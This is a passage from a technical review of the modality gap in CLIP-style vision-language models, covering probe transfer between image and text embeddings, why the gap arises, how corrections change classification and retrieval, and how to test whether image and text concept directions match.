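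Later tools extend the approach. *TextCAVs* (2024) makes concept activation vectors from text and, like Text-to-Concept, uses a linear layer to relate them to other vision models. *LADDER* (2024) searches captions or radiology reports for attributes missing from a classifier's error groups, such as chest tubes in patients with a collapsed lung.

### Training on text and deploying on images

Many applications depend on transfer from text to images, the weaker direction in the experiments above. *LaFTer* (2023) trained an image classifier on class descriptions from the language model GPT-3 combined with standard templates. *Data-free Multi-label Image Recognition via LLM-powered Prompt Tuning* (2024) adapted CLIP to recognise several objects per image without any training images. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) tuned CLIP's prompts on a balanced set of generated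 texts and did about as well as methods that use labelled images. However, it notes that training on text alone may lead to overfitting. This matches the ImageNet result, where a probe fitted the texts almost perfectly but classified only half the photographs correctly.

Captioning systems use the same substitution. A decoder learns to reconstruct a caption from its text embedding, and in use it receives an image embedding instead. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) describes the modality gap as a critical problem for such systems and notes that most of them add random noise to the embeddings during training. Zhang and colleagues combine centring, which removes the constant offset, with noise during training, which makes the decoder less sensitive to the differences between individual pairs. *TextME* (2026) also uses centring,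 so that projection networks trained on text can be used with other modalities.

These systems show that transfer is useful, but they test it imperfectly because a powerful decoder can compensate for mismatched embeddings. A linear classifier is easier to interpret. In *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*, Kim, Bae and Kim (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, continued training them on ten selected descriptions per class, and tested them on images. Accuracy rose on all nine datasets, by 1.6 points on average. The largest gain was on bird species, from 71.3% to 75.1%, and the smallest gains were half a point. Descriptions from four earlier methods lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 94.3% to about 93.5%. Training on text can therefore improve an image classifier, depending on the content of the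 text.

### Transfer within a single encoder

*Reading Between the Layers* tests transfer without a text encoder. The researchers rendered class names as images in various fonts and passed these and ordinary photographs through the same vision model. They trained logistic probes on photographs from 143 categories and tested them on the images of words, then did the reverse. In the CLIP-like model, the late rise in transfer mentioned earlier occurred in the last tenth of the network.

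In DINO and MAE, two models of similar size trained on images alone, probes could decode the categories from both photographs and pictured words, but transfer between the two stayed near chance in every layer. A probe may therefore fail to transfer even when both kinds of input share an encoder and a space. A larger DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, did show clear transfer. Transfer therefore doesn't require training on paired captions, perhaps because many web images contain writing next to the things it names. The study averages the two transfer directions, so its results don't show whether one was weaker.

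*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) fitted a map between a separately trained image model and text model on a set of illustrated news articles. Using this map, an image classifier could classify the articles' text, and did so better than it classified their pictures. This supports match after mapping, because the classifier depends on the fitted map.

### Why partial overlap is enough

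As the earlier example with one weak common axis showed, transfer requires only some overlap between the image probe's weights and the direction that separates the texts. How much is enough depends on how well separated the texts are. Suppose that centred texts with and without the concept lie a distance $D$ apart, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best text probe has an accuracy of $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$. An image probe with its threshold halfway between the two groups and weights at an angle $\theta$ to the text direction has an accuracy of

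$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{2\sigma}\right).$$

| Cosine with the text direction | Accuracy if the text probe reaches 99% | Accuracy if the text probe reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 62% |

When texts with and without the concept are well separated, a cosine of 0.5 between the image probe's weights and the text direction is enough to classify the texts with around 90% accuracy, even though only a quarter of the weights' squared length lies along that direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a similar average cosine, 0.49, between image and text directions from sparse autoencoders for 65 COCO categories.

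The overlapping part may also represent something broader than the labelled concept. A probe trained on photographs of dogs and cars could transfer to captions through a general difference between animals and vehicles. To check, a researcher can apply the probe to captions about cats and trucks. If it separates dog captions from car captions with 95% accuracy and cat captions from truck captions with 93%, most of what transferred is the broader category. With many concepts, the researcher can run every image probe on the texts for every concept. There is evidence that "dog" itself transfers only if the dog probe scores captions about dogs higher than captions about cats, wolves and other similar animals.

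## The modality gap and how it distorts the tests

A linear probe can transfer despite the modality gap if the gap is the same for every image-text pair and the probe's weight vector is orthogonal to it. Many other tests reflect both the gap and the concept, including cosines between raw embeddings, nearest-neighbour searches and probes trained on pooled data.

### The shape of the gap

Each modality's embeddings occupy a narrow cone. Liang and colleagues compared the CLIP embeddings of 5,000 COCO photographs with one another, then did the same for captions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 in both cases, whereas vectors scattered evenly in every direction would average 0.

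The length of the mean embedding gives the same information, because its square equals the average cosine between two random members of the set. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length for CLIP was 0.69 for COCO photographs, 0.97 for chest X-rays and 0.99 for photographs of the retina. Two random chest X-rays therefore have a cosine of about 0.94 on average, whatever diseases they show.

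The two cones point in different directions. Liang and colleagues found a distance of 0.82 between the mean photograph embedding and the mean caption embedding. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, found angles of 71 to 75 degrees between the two means on three classification datasets. A linear classifier can tell the modalities apart almost perfectly. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, report 99.98% accuracy for one on a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO.

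The difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding is a single vector, so it always has one direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, tested whether this direction also dominates the variation in pooled image and text embeddings. In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, the axis along which the pooled embeddings vary most accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the means. An embedding's position on that axis identified its modality without error. Anyone looking for the main directions in a mixed set of embeddings will therefore find modality first.

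*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that a few embedding coordinates account for most of the gap. But when Yi and colleagues removed such coordinates from CLIP, the angle between the means fell only from 74.7 to 72.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, while zero-shot accuracy fell from 89% to 15%. The two results are compatible because removing the largest coordinates shortens both mean vectors, so the distance between them can shrink a lot while the angle hardly changes. The drop in accuracy suggests that these coordinates also carry information about content.

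A cone is only a rough description. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) describe two separate ellipsoidal shells and relate the shells' geometry to the model's uncertainty about its inputs. Subtracting the means moves two ellipsoids to the same centre but does not give them the same shape. This fits Sharma and Saxena, who found that they could still distinguish the image and text distributions after full centring in 21 of 23 cases.

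### Why the gap arises

Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues passed the same data through 25 randomly initialised copies of a network, and each copy put its embeddings in a different cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.99, and even random noise inputs produced a cone. They proved that, in a simplified network, each layer tends to reduce the angle between any two vectors. A CLIP-like model has two encoders with separate random weights, so it starts with two separate cones.

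Training does not bring the cones together. Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on COCO. The first started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with one of 1.30. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings before training to reduce the gap to 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the size of the final gap, but training creates a gap even when the embeddings start almost together.

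Mager and colleagues isolated the effect of training more cleanly. They gave two small image encoders identical initial weights and trained them to match two distorted versions of the same handwritten digit, so the two "modalities" differed only in which encoder processed the image. At a temperature of 0.01, the value that CLIP reaches in training, the encoders' mean embeddings were 0.75 apart after training, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures above about 0.09, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier performed at chance. A gap can therefore arise even when the encoders receive the same kind of data and start from the same weights.

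Mager and colleagues trace the effect of temperature to the pairs that a model ranks wrongly. For example, suppose a model compares each of two images with its own caption and one wrong caption. For the first image, the wrong caption's similarity is higher by 0.05. For the second, the right caption's similarity is higher by 0.10. Halving both differences leaves both rankings unchanged.

| Temperature | Combined loss before | Combined loss after halving the differences |
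|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.01 | 2.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

At the low temperature, the loss from the error dominates, and the model can nearly halve that loss without correcting the error if it makes all the similarities more alike, for example by squeezing the captions into a tight cluster some distance from the images. At the higher temperature, this no longer helps.

Results from Liang and colleagues fit this account. They shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and recalculated the contrastive loss. At CLIP's own temperature, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap reduced the loss. They also simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere, with two pairs mismatched so that each of their images was closer to the other's caption than to its own. The simulation reproduced the repulsion between modalities at low temperature,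 and the repulsion vanished when they removed the mismatch. Web data contain many near-mismatches, such as two dog photos with captions that fit either photo.

Schrodi and colleagues propose a different cause, information imbalance. Captions mention much less than images show, so one caption can suit many images. They attribute both the gap and "object bias", a tendency to favour objects over attributes such as colour, to this imbalance. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, object that in the simplest case of imbalance, two images with one caption, the loss is lowest when all three points coincide, which leaves no gap. But a case with three points reveals little about a model that has to rank thousands of vague captions. Vague captions make ranking errors harder to avoid, so imbalance could widen the gap through the mechanism that Mager and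 colleagues describe. Imbalance can't be a necessary cause, because the two digit encoders developed a gap even though neither view was systematically less informative.

Two recent theories disagree about the role of dimension collapse, in which a modality's embeddings fill only some of the available dimensions. Yi and colleagues proved that with unrestricted encoders, the contrastive loss reaches its minimum when every image coincides with its caption, which leaves no gap. This holds even if each modality is confined to a cone. But if each modality is confined to its own flat subspace, the gap shrinks only to the smallest possible angle between the subspaces. They conclude that dimension collapse is the true origin of the gap, and show that CLIP's embeddings collapse in this way.

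Chowers and colleagues tested that conclusion in simulations. Embeddings that started with equal variance in every dimension still ended with a gap, and embeddings that started fully collapsed ended without one. In their own account, the gap survives because its gradient vanishes. Suppose all images have the value $a$ on some axis and all texts have the value $b$. Training then moves text $i$ along that axis in proportion to

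$$(a-b)\,\frac{1-S_i}{2},$$

where $S_i$ is the total probability that all the images in the batch assign to text $i$. Once the model matches most pairs correctly, each text receives a total of about 1, and the movement stops with the gap still in place. The remaining training aligns images and texts along the other axes. Earlier in training, the same forces reduce each modality's variation along the gap, which explains why the gap is nearly perpendicular to the variation within each modality.

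The theorems of Yi and colleagues and of Chowers and colleagues don't contradict each other, because the former describe where the loss is lowest and the latter describe the path that training takes. But the simulations undermine the claim that dimension collapse is the only cause of the gap. The account by Chowers and colleagues is also incomplete, because it starts from two separate clusters and can't explain how a gap grows from almost zero. The combined evidence best supports the view that low temperature and unavoidable ranking errors cause the gap, and that separate initial cones make it larger.

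### How the gap distorts a concept test

Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the mean image and text embeddings and $g=\bar x-\bar y$ for the gap. The similarity of an image and a text then has four parts:

$$x\cdot y=\bar x\cdot\bar y+\bar x\cdot(y-\bar y)+(x-\bar x)\cdot\bar y+(x-\bar x)\cdot(y-\bar y).$$

The first part is the same for every pair. The second depends only on the text, and the third only on the image. Only the last part compares the content of the image and the text.

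An invented example with four coordinates shows how misleading the total can be. The first coordinate is the same for all embeddings, the second separates images from texts, and the last two carry content. A dog photo lies at (0.768, 0.576, 0.28, 0) and a cat photo at (0.768, 0.576, −0.28, 0). In the first case, the texts use the same content axis as the photos, with "dog" at (0.768, −0.576, 0.28, 0) and "cat" at (0.768, −0.576, −0.28, 0). In the second case, the texts use the other content axis, with "dog" at (0.768, −0.576, 0, 0.28) and "cat" at (0.768, −0.576, 0, −0.28).

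| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo and cat photo | 0.84 | −1 |
| Dog photo and "dog", same content axis | 0.34 | 1 |
| Dog photo and "cat", same content axis | 0.18 | −1 |
| Dog photo and "dog", different content axes | 0.26 | 0 |

The raw cosine between the dog photo and "dog" is 0.34 if the concept has the same axis in both modalities and 0.26 if it does not. After centring, the values are 1 and 0 respectively. The dog photo also has a much higher raw cosine with a cat photo than with the word "dog", because both photos lie in the image cone.

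Taking a difference within one modality avoids the problem for photos, as it does for pairs of prompts. The dog photo minus the cat photo is (0, 0, 0.56, 0) both before and after centring.

The mean has to come from data similar to the test data. Embeddings of chest X-rays share a large component that embeddings of everyday photographs lack, so subtracting the mean of everyday photographs leaves much of that component in place. Two X-rays would still appear similar for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

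Centring only the text vectors, by subtracting the mean text embedding, has mixed results. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) use a concept's text vector to find images and image regions that show the concept, then hide those regions and measure how a classifier's output changes. In one comparison on faces, centring raised the correlation with reference results from 0.19 to 0.35 for an OpenCLIP model but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.37 for CLIP. On everyday scenes, it raised the correlation for all four encoders tested. When they also made the concept vectors perpendicular to one another, centring helped in only four of the eight cases.

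#### Concept sets that differ in modality

Some researchers pool images and texts to find one direction for both. If the examples with the concept contain more images than the examples without it, the direction partly detects modality. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the shares of images in the two sets, and let $v$ be the true concept difference, the same in both modalities. The difference between the pooled means is

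$$v+(p_+-p_-)\,g.$$

Suppose 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are images, the gap has length 0.82, and $v$ has length 0.4 and is perpendicular to the gap. The gap then adds a component of length 0.66 to the pooled direction, which has a cosine of only 0.52 with the concept. A classifier that detected only modality would reach 90% accuracy on this set. Scoring images and texts separately, with equal weight on positives and negatives, reveals the problem because this classifier's accuracy would then be 50% in each modality.

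#### Shifted thresholds

When a probe with weights $w$ moves from images to texts, the gap lowers its average score by $w\cdot g$. Even a small overlap between the weights and the gap can matter. If $w$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with a gap of length 0.82, the shift is 0.082. CLIP's embeddings of COCO photographs have a total variance of about 0.52. If that variance were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the standard deviation in any one direction would be 0.032, and the shift would be about 2.6 standard deviations.

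Suppose the two classes of text lie two standard deviations either side of the correct threshold. A probe with that threshold has 97.7% accuracy. After the shift its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi(2-2.6)+\Phi(2+2.6)\right]\approx 64\%,$$

although its direction still separates the classes as well as before. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the damage depends on the concept. The AUC does not change.

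#### Mixed searches

Searching for a concept's nearest neighbours among images and texts together mostly returns items from the query's own modality. Sharma and Saxena searched such mixed pools for each query's counterpart in the other modality. They scored the top ten results with NDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 if no relevant item appears. The average score was 0.0002. Removing the gap axis raised it to 0.216, while removing random axes had no effect. To find the captions nearest an image direction, a researcher should therefore search only captions or centre both modalities first.

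### Whether closing the gap helps

Liang and colleagues varied the gap in CLIP and found the size that gave the highest accuracy on each dataset. A wider gap was best for CIFAR-10 and a narrower one for CIFAR-100, but accuracy improved by less than a percentage point on both. The largest gain in classification was on satellite images, where narrowing the gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%.

Later studies found larger effects, in both directions, partly because "closing the gap" covers several operations. Sharma and Saxena compared four of them on CLIP and SigLIP models:

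| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy | Retrieval from the other modality (mean recall) | Retrieval from a mixed pool (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the modality's average position on the gap axis | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.132 |
| Remove the gap axis | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Remove the gap axis, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.122 |
| Subtract the modality's full mean, then rescale to length 1 | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.169 |

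The first two operations left almost the same distance between the means, 0.058. The third adds only a rescaling to the second, yet it lost four times as much classification accuracy. The size of the remaining gap therefore doesn't predict the effect on accuracy.

#### Unequal changes to class scores

In zero-shot classification, subtracting a constant vector $a$ from every class vector changes all the scores for an image vector $x$ by the same amount, $-x\cdot a$, so the predicted class stays the same unless the vectors are rescaled. Subtracting $a$ from the image vector can change the predicted class, because the score of each class $j$ changes by $-a\cdot c_j$, which depends on the class vector $c_j$.

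For example, suppose that images average 0.40 on the gap axis, and that the prompts for "dog" and "cat" lie at −0.40 and −0.45. Subtracting the images' average position raises the "dog" score by 0.16 and the "cat" score by 0.18, so "cat" gains 0.02 on "dog" for every image, whatever the image shows. In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, this subtraction changed 27% of all predictions, turning 7.8% of images from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

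Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that such advantages can push predictions into a few classes, which they call prediction hubs. They shifted images by $-\alpha g$ and texts by $+\alpha g$, so that $\alpha=0.5$ makes the means coincide before rescaling. For a fixed image, the only change that differs between classes is

$$-\alpha\,g\cdot c_j=\alpha\,(\bar y\cdot c_j-\bar x\cdot c_j).$$

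The correction therefore favours classes whose prompts resemble the average text more than they resemble the average image. Across ten datasets at $\alpha=0.5$, $-g\cdot c_j$ had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to a class, and 0.78 with the number of images that were classified correctly before the correction but wrongly assigned to that class afterwards.

Sato and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated a model's predictions are. It is 0 when the model predicts every class equally often, and 0.45 when the model assigns 100 images to four classes in the proportions 70, 10, 10 and 10. Moderate shifts often made predictions less concentrated and more accurate, while larger shifts had the opposite effect even though the gap kept shrinking. CLIPRefine, a method that narrows the gap through further training, showed a similar but weaker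 link between concentration and accuracy, though the evidence for that method is only a correlation. In a concept test, if many more images are suddenly assigned to a few concepts after a correction, this suggests that the correction has introduced a bias.

Full centring instead subtracts $\bar x\cdot c_j$, the average score of class $j$ over all images, before rescaling. Some prompts score highly on almost any photograph, and the subtraction removes their advantage without favouring prompts that resemble the average text. That probably explains why full centring improved accuracy in Sharma and Saxena's experiments, at least on datasets where all classes are about equally common.

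#### Rescaling in retrieval

Removing the gap axis leaves an embedding with length $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, where $\beta$ is its position on that axis. Rescaling to length 1 then stretches some captions more than others. A caption with $\beta=-0.5$ is stretched by a factor of 1.15 and one with $\beta=-0.6$ by 1.25, which gives the second caption an advantage of about 8% for every image. Sharma and Saxena tested whether this explains the lost recall by adjusting the scores for length, with a formula based on the geometry of the embeddings. The adjustment recovered 95% of the loss on average, though its benefits varied between settings.

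#### Robustness to noise

Chowers and colleagues added random noise to text embeddings and measured how often the model's choice stayed the same. The choice was more stable when the modality gap was smaller, a benefit that ordinary accuracy does not measure. This held across several models and two tasks, zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images.

Closing the modality gap makes image labels less sensitive to noise in the captions. Noise in two captions tilts the boundary between them, and the tilt moves the boundary more at points farther from the captions. With figures typical of CLIP, an image lies about 1.09 from the average caption before the gap is closed and 0.72 afterwards, which reduces the effect of the noise by about a third. An image whose margin equals one standard deviation of the noise would keep its label 84% of the time before the gap is closed and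 93% afterwards.

Accuracy without noise did not change, unlike in the other studies. Chowers and colleagues moved the texts only along the part of the gap that is perpendicular to the differences between captions, so every caption's distance from a given image changed equally. That part can be small, and with 1,000 class prompts in 512 dimensions it can disappear, because the differences between prompts can span the whole space. For such cases, Chowers and colleagues propose an approximation that ignores directions in which the captions vary little but loses some accuracy.

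The method also improved accuracy when answers to questions about images were reworded, even though rewording does not behave like random noise. This is useful for prompt-based concept tests, where changing only the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. But a more stable answer can still be wrong, and stability alone does not show that the concept's image and text directions match.

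#### Probes trained on both modalities

Restrepo and colleagues joined each image embedding to its text embedding and trained linear probes on the result, using four medical and four general datasets. Partly closing the gap raised AUC on every dataset, but closing it completely sometimes lowered AUC slightly. They attribute the decline to lost modality-specific information. But a constant shift cannot add or remove information for a linear probe with a free bias, because the bias can cancel the shift. The changes in AUC must therefore come from the rescaling after each shift or from the effect of off-centre data on training.

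### What the size of the gap says about shared concepts

The size of the gap does not determine whether images and texts share concepts. In the dog and cat example, the concepts match perfectly despite a large gap. In case C, images and texts carry the concept on separate axes, so the concept directions are perpendicular, but there is no gap because both modalities have a mean of zero.

Gap size and performance can also vary separately in trained models. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with several losses. One version raised the temperature to 0.7, and another added terms that reward alignment and an even spread of embeddings. A third, xNCE, takes some wrong pairs from within a single modality, so moving the modalities apart no longer helps the model reject every wrong pair.

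| Further training | Gap | Image probes for 80 objects (mean average precision) | Recall@1, image to text | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, temperature 0.01 | 0.88 | 18.2% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature 0.7 | 0.02 | 70.5% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Added alignment and spread terms | 0.12 | 60.0% | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 17.9% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
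| xNCE, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 28.9% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Two of these models have a gap of 0.12, but they differ by 10 points on ImageNet and by 42 points in the probe test. The model with the smallest gap is the worst at retrieval and zero-shot classification. A low probe score may reflect slow learning by the probe rather than missing information, because the probes were trained while the encoders were still changing, and the classes lie close together at low temperature.

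Even the ranking of models by gap size depends on the measure. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, added small trained networks to FLAVA, another image-text model. Some of these networks output vectors of length 1, and others output non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which usually lie much closer together. To compare the two kinds, they divided the distance between the means by the typical spread within a modality:

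$$\frac{\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathbb E\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2\right)}}.$$

On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, converting one network's output to numbers that sum to 1 cut the distance between the means from 0.246 to 0.022. The relative gap, however, rose from 0.277 to 0.324.

For a concept test, the gap's average size matters less than its variation between categories, which no constant shift can remove.

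## Comparing the image direction with the text direction

A constant gap between the modalities shifts all images or all texts by the same amount. This shift does not change the difference between class means or the weights of a probe with an unpenalised bias, so researchers can compare an image direction with a text direction without centring. The cosine between the two directions also depends on how noisy each estimate is and on how similar unrelated directions tend to be, which makes it harder to interpret.

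### Computing the cosine

For an image probe with weights $w_I$ and a text probe with weights $w_T$,

$$\cos(w_I,w_T)=\frac{w_I\cdot w_T}{\lVert w_I\rVert\,\lVert w_T\rVert}.$$

The two probes need the same kind of negatives, scaling and weight penalty. Comparing the differences of class means is also useful if images and texts have different covariances. A probe that chooses between several colours has one weight vector per colour. Adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change the predictions, so it is best to subtract their average before comparing directions.

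Noise in the weights lowers the cosine. To estimate by how much, the researcher can split each modality's training data in half and train a probe on each half. Let $r_I$ be the cosine between the two image probes and $r_T$ the cosine between the two text probes. If the errors in the halves are independent, the cosine between the underlying directions is roughly

$$\frac{\cos(w_I,w_T)}{\sqrt{r_I\,r_T}},$$

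where $w_I$ and $w_T$ also come from half the data. With $r_I=0.5$, $r_T=0.72$ and a measured cosine of 0.30, the corrected value is 0.50. Even a corrected cosine near zero does not rule out probe transfer, as the earlier example with one weak common axis showed.

### How high a cosine chance can produce

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, which is the variance of the cosine. With 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07.

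This baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real embeddings vary much more along some axes than others, and estimated directions tend to favour the same few axes. If independent image and text directions average zero and have covariance matrices $C_I$ and $C_T$, their cosine has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_I C_T)}{\operatorname{tr}(C_I)\operatorname{tr}(C_T)}},$$

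where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose that the same 20 of 768 axes hold half the variance in both modalities. The standard deviation is then 0.11, three times the simple figure. A cosine of 0.09 would be 2.5 standard deviations from zero by the simple baseline and only 0.8 by the better one.

CLIP's embeddings are uneven enough for this to matter. The pair-specific differences between photographs and captions described earlier had cosines with a standard deviation of 0.10, whereas vectors spread evenly in 512 dimensions would give 0.044. Magistri and colleagues found a similar unevenness in the matrices that project features into the shared space. The product of the image and text matrices stretches a broad middle band of directions about equally, but stretches roughly 50 directions at each end very differently.

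A permutation null avoids having to model the variance. With several concepts, the researcher computes the cosine of every image direction with every text direction, then shuffles the concept names in one modality. An invented example:

| | "dog" in texts | "cat" in texts | "car" in texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in images | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Cat in images | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Car in images | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

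The matching pairs average 0.36. Swapping the names "dog" and "cat" in the texts lowers the average only to 0.32, so most of the match for dog and cat comes from something the two animals share. A test of "dog" itself should shuffle names only among animals. It also needs more than three concepts, because three names have only six orderings, which makes 1/6 the smallest possible p-value.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general version for any similarity score. After $R$ shuffles, the p-value is

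$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge\text{observed score}\}}{R+1}.$$

They also rescale the observed score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ and set negative results to zero, where $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled and observed scores together. If $\tau=0.12$, a cosine of 0.20 becomes 0.09. Researchers who search many layers for the best match must repeat the search after every shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this by applying the same shuffle to every layer before taking the maximum.

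Shuffling the individual labels and retraining one of the probes gives a weaker null. It compares a real direction with noise from the same embeddings, whereas shuffling the concept names compares it with the directions of other real concepts.

### Attribute-object binding in CLIP

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. A model that represents each scene as an unordered list of its colours and shapes, known as a bag of words, cannot tell the two pictures apart. CLIP often matches such pictures to the wrong caption. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether CLIP's embeddings lack information about which colour belongs to which shape or encode it differently in images and texts.

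Three datasets provided computer-generated scenes, each with two objects and a caption such as "red cube and blue sphere". CLEVR has 3 shapes in 8 colours, PUG:SPAR has 32 animals with 4 colours or textures, and PUG:SPARE has 12 animals in 8 colours. For each kind of object, one linear probe predicted its colour from CLIP's 768-dimensional image embeddings and another from the text embeddings. The test scenes contained new combinations of two objects.

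| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image probes, accuracy | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Text probes, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random guess among the colours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CLIP chooses the right caption over the swapped one | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Cosine of image and text probe weights | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| The same cosine after a fitted linear map | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
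| Right caption chosen after the map | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The probes show that each modality encodes which colour belongs to which object. Results on PUG:SPAR are weak evidence for this because the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a probe can infer the attribute partly from position. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, and the probes still succeeded on it.

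As a control, they trained new encoders to report which colours a CLEVR scene contained without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for texts. A true bag of words would allow only about 0.56, because the probe would have to guess which colour the cube has, except in the roughly one scene in eight where both objects have the same colour. The control encoders must therefore have retained some binding between colours and objects that their task did not require, which makes them a demanding baseline. CLIP's lead over them is large for images and smaller for texts.

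Binding also persists in more crowded scenes. With up to ten objects, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for texts but fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 for images. In another experiment, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification with captions stayed at chance. This result is less conclusive than the colour probes, because separate counts of spheres and green objects could reveal the extra sphere without any binding. However, it would be surprising if CLIP encoded exact counts of that many objects.

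#### What caption choice measures

CLIP chooses between the right caption and the swapped one at close to the chance level of 0.50. Let $x$ and $y$ be the embeddings of one scene and its caption, and $x'$ and $y'$ those of the scene with its colours swapped. Adding up how strongly each image favours its own caption gives

$$(x\cdot y-x\cdot y')+(x'\cdot y'-x'\cdot y)=(x-x')\cdot(y-y').$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of the image difference and the text difference, so it measures whether the two modalities encode the binding along a common direction. Accuracy is a cruder measure. If one image is more similar to its own caption by 0.06 and the other is more similar to the wrong caption by 0.02, accuracy is 50%, but the signed gaps sum to 0.04 and the directions partly agree. Koishigarina and colleagues plotted average similarities and found no difference between correct and swapped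 captions. If both versions of each scene are equally common, the image and text differences are therefore close to perpendicular on average.

This makes the cosines of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 harder to interpret. A probe for "the cube is red" can put some weight on redness anywhere in the scene, and CLIP does match redness between images and texts, so some of the cosine may come from colour alone. Subtracting the weights for "the sphere is red" from those for "the cube is red" would cancel this common part. The cosine between the image and text versions of that difference would be a better test of binding.

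Koishigarina and colleagues joined the weights for all objects and colours into one long vector before taking the cosine. This gives an average of the separate cosines in which probes with larger weights count for more. They report no baseline from mismatched probes, such as the image probe for cubes compared with the text probe for spheres. The cosines are clearly low, but without that baseline it is uncertain whether they are above chance.

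### Whether the linear map reveals alignment or creates it

The fitted map is a 768 × 768 matrix $A$ that multiplies the text embeddings, so the score becomes $x\cdot(Ay)$. Koishigarina and colleagues kept CLIP frozen, started $A$ as the identity and trained it with the contrastive loss, adding swapped captions as extra wrong answers. The map raised caption-choice accuracy on CLEVR to 0.95 and recall@1 over all the captions in the dataset from 0.36 to 0.93. They conclude that the binding was already in the embeddings and that CLIP fails because its image and text embeddings are poorly aligned.

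The probes support the claim that the information was present, but they do not show that images and texts organised it in a similar way, because a matrix with 589,824 adjustable numbers can create a correspondence that did not exist. CLEVR's training set has only 154 combinations of objects, or at most 308 captions if either object can come first. A linear map in 768 dimensions can map that many linearly independent vectors to any targets, so perfect training accuracy does not show that the correspondence already existed.

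The test combinations are new, but every colour-shape pair in them also occurs in training. If a caption's embedding is roughly the sum of one vector for "red cube" and another for "blue sphere", the map only has to learn where to send each of the 24 possible vectors. It can then handle any combination, even if the image and text embeddings arrange the 24 pairs in unrelated ways.

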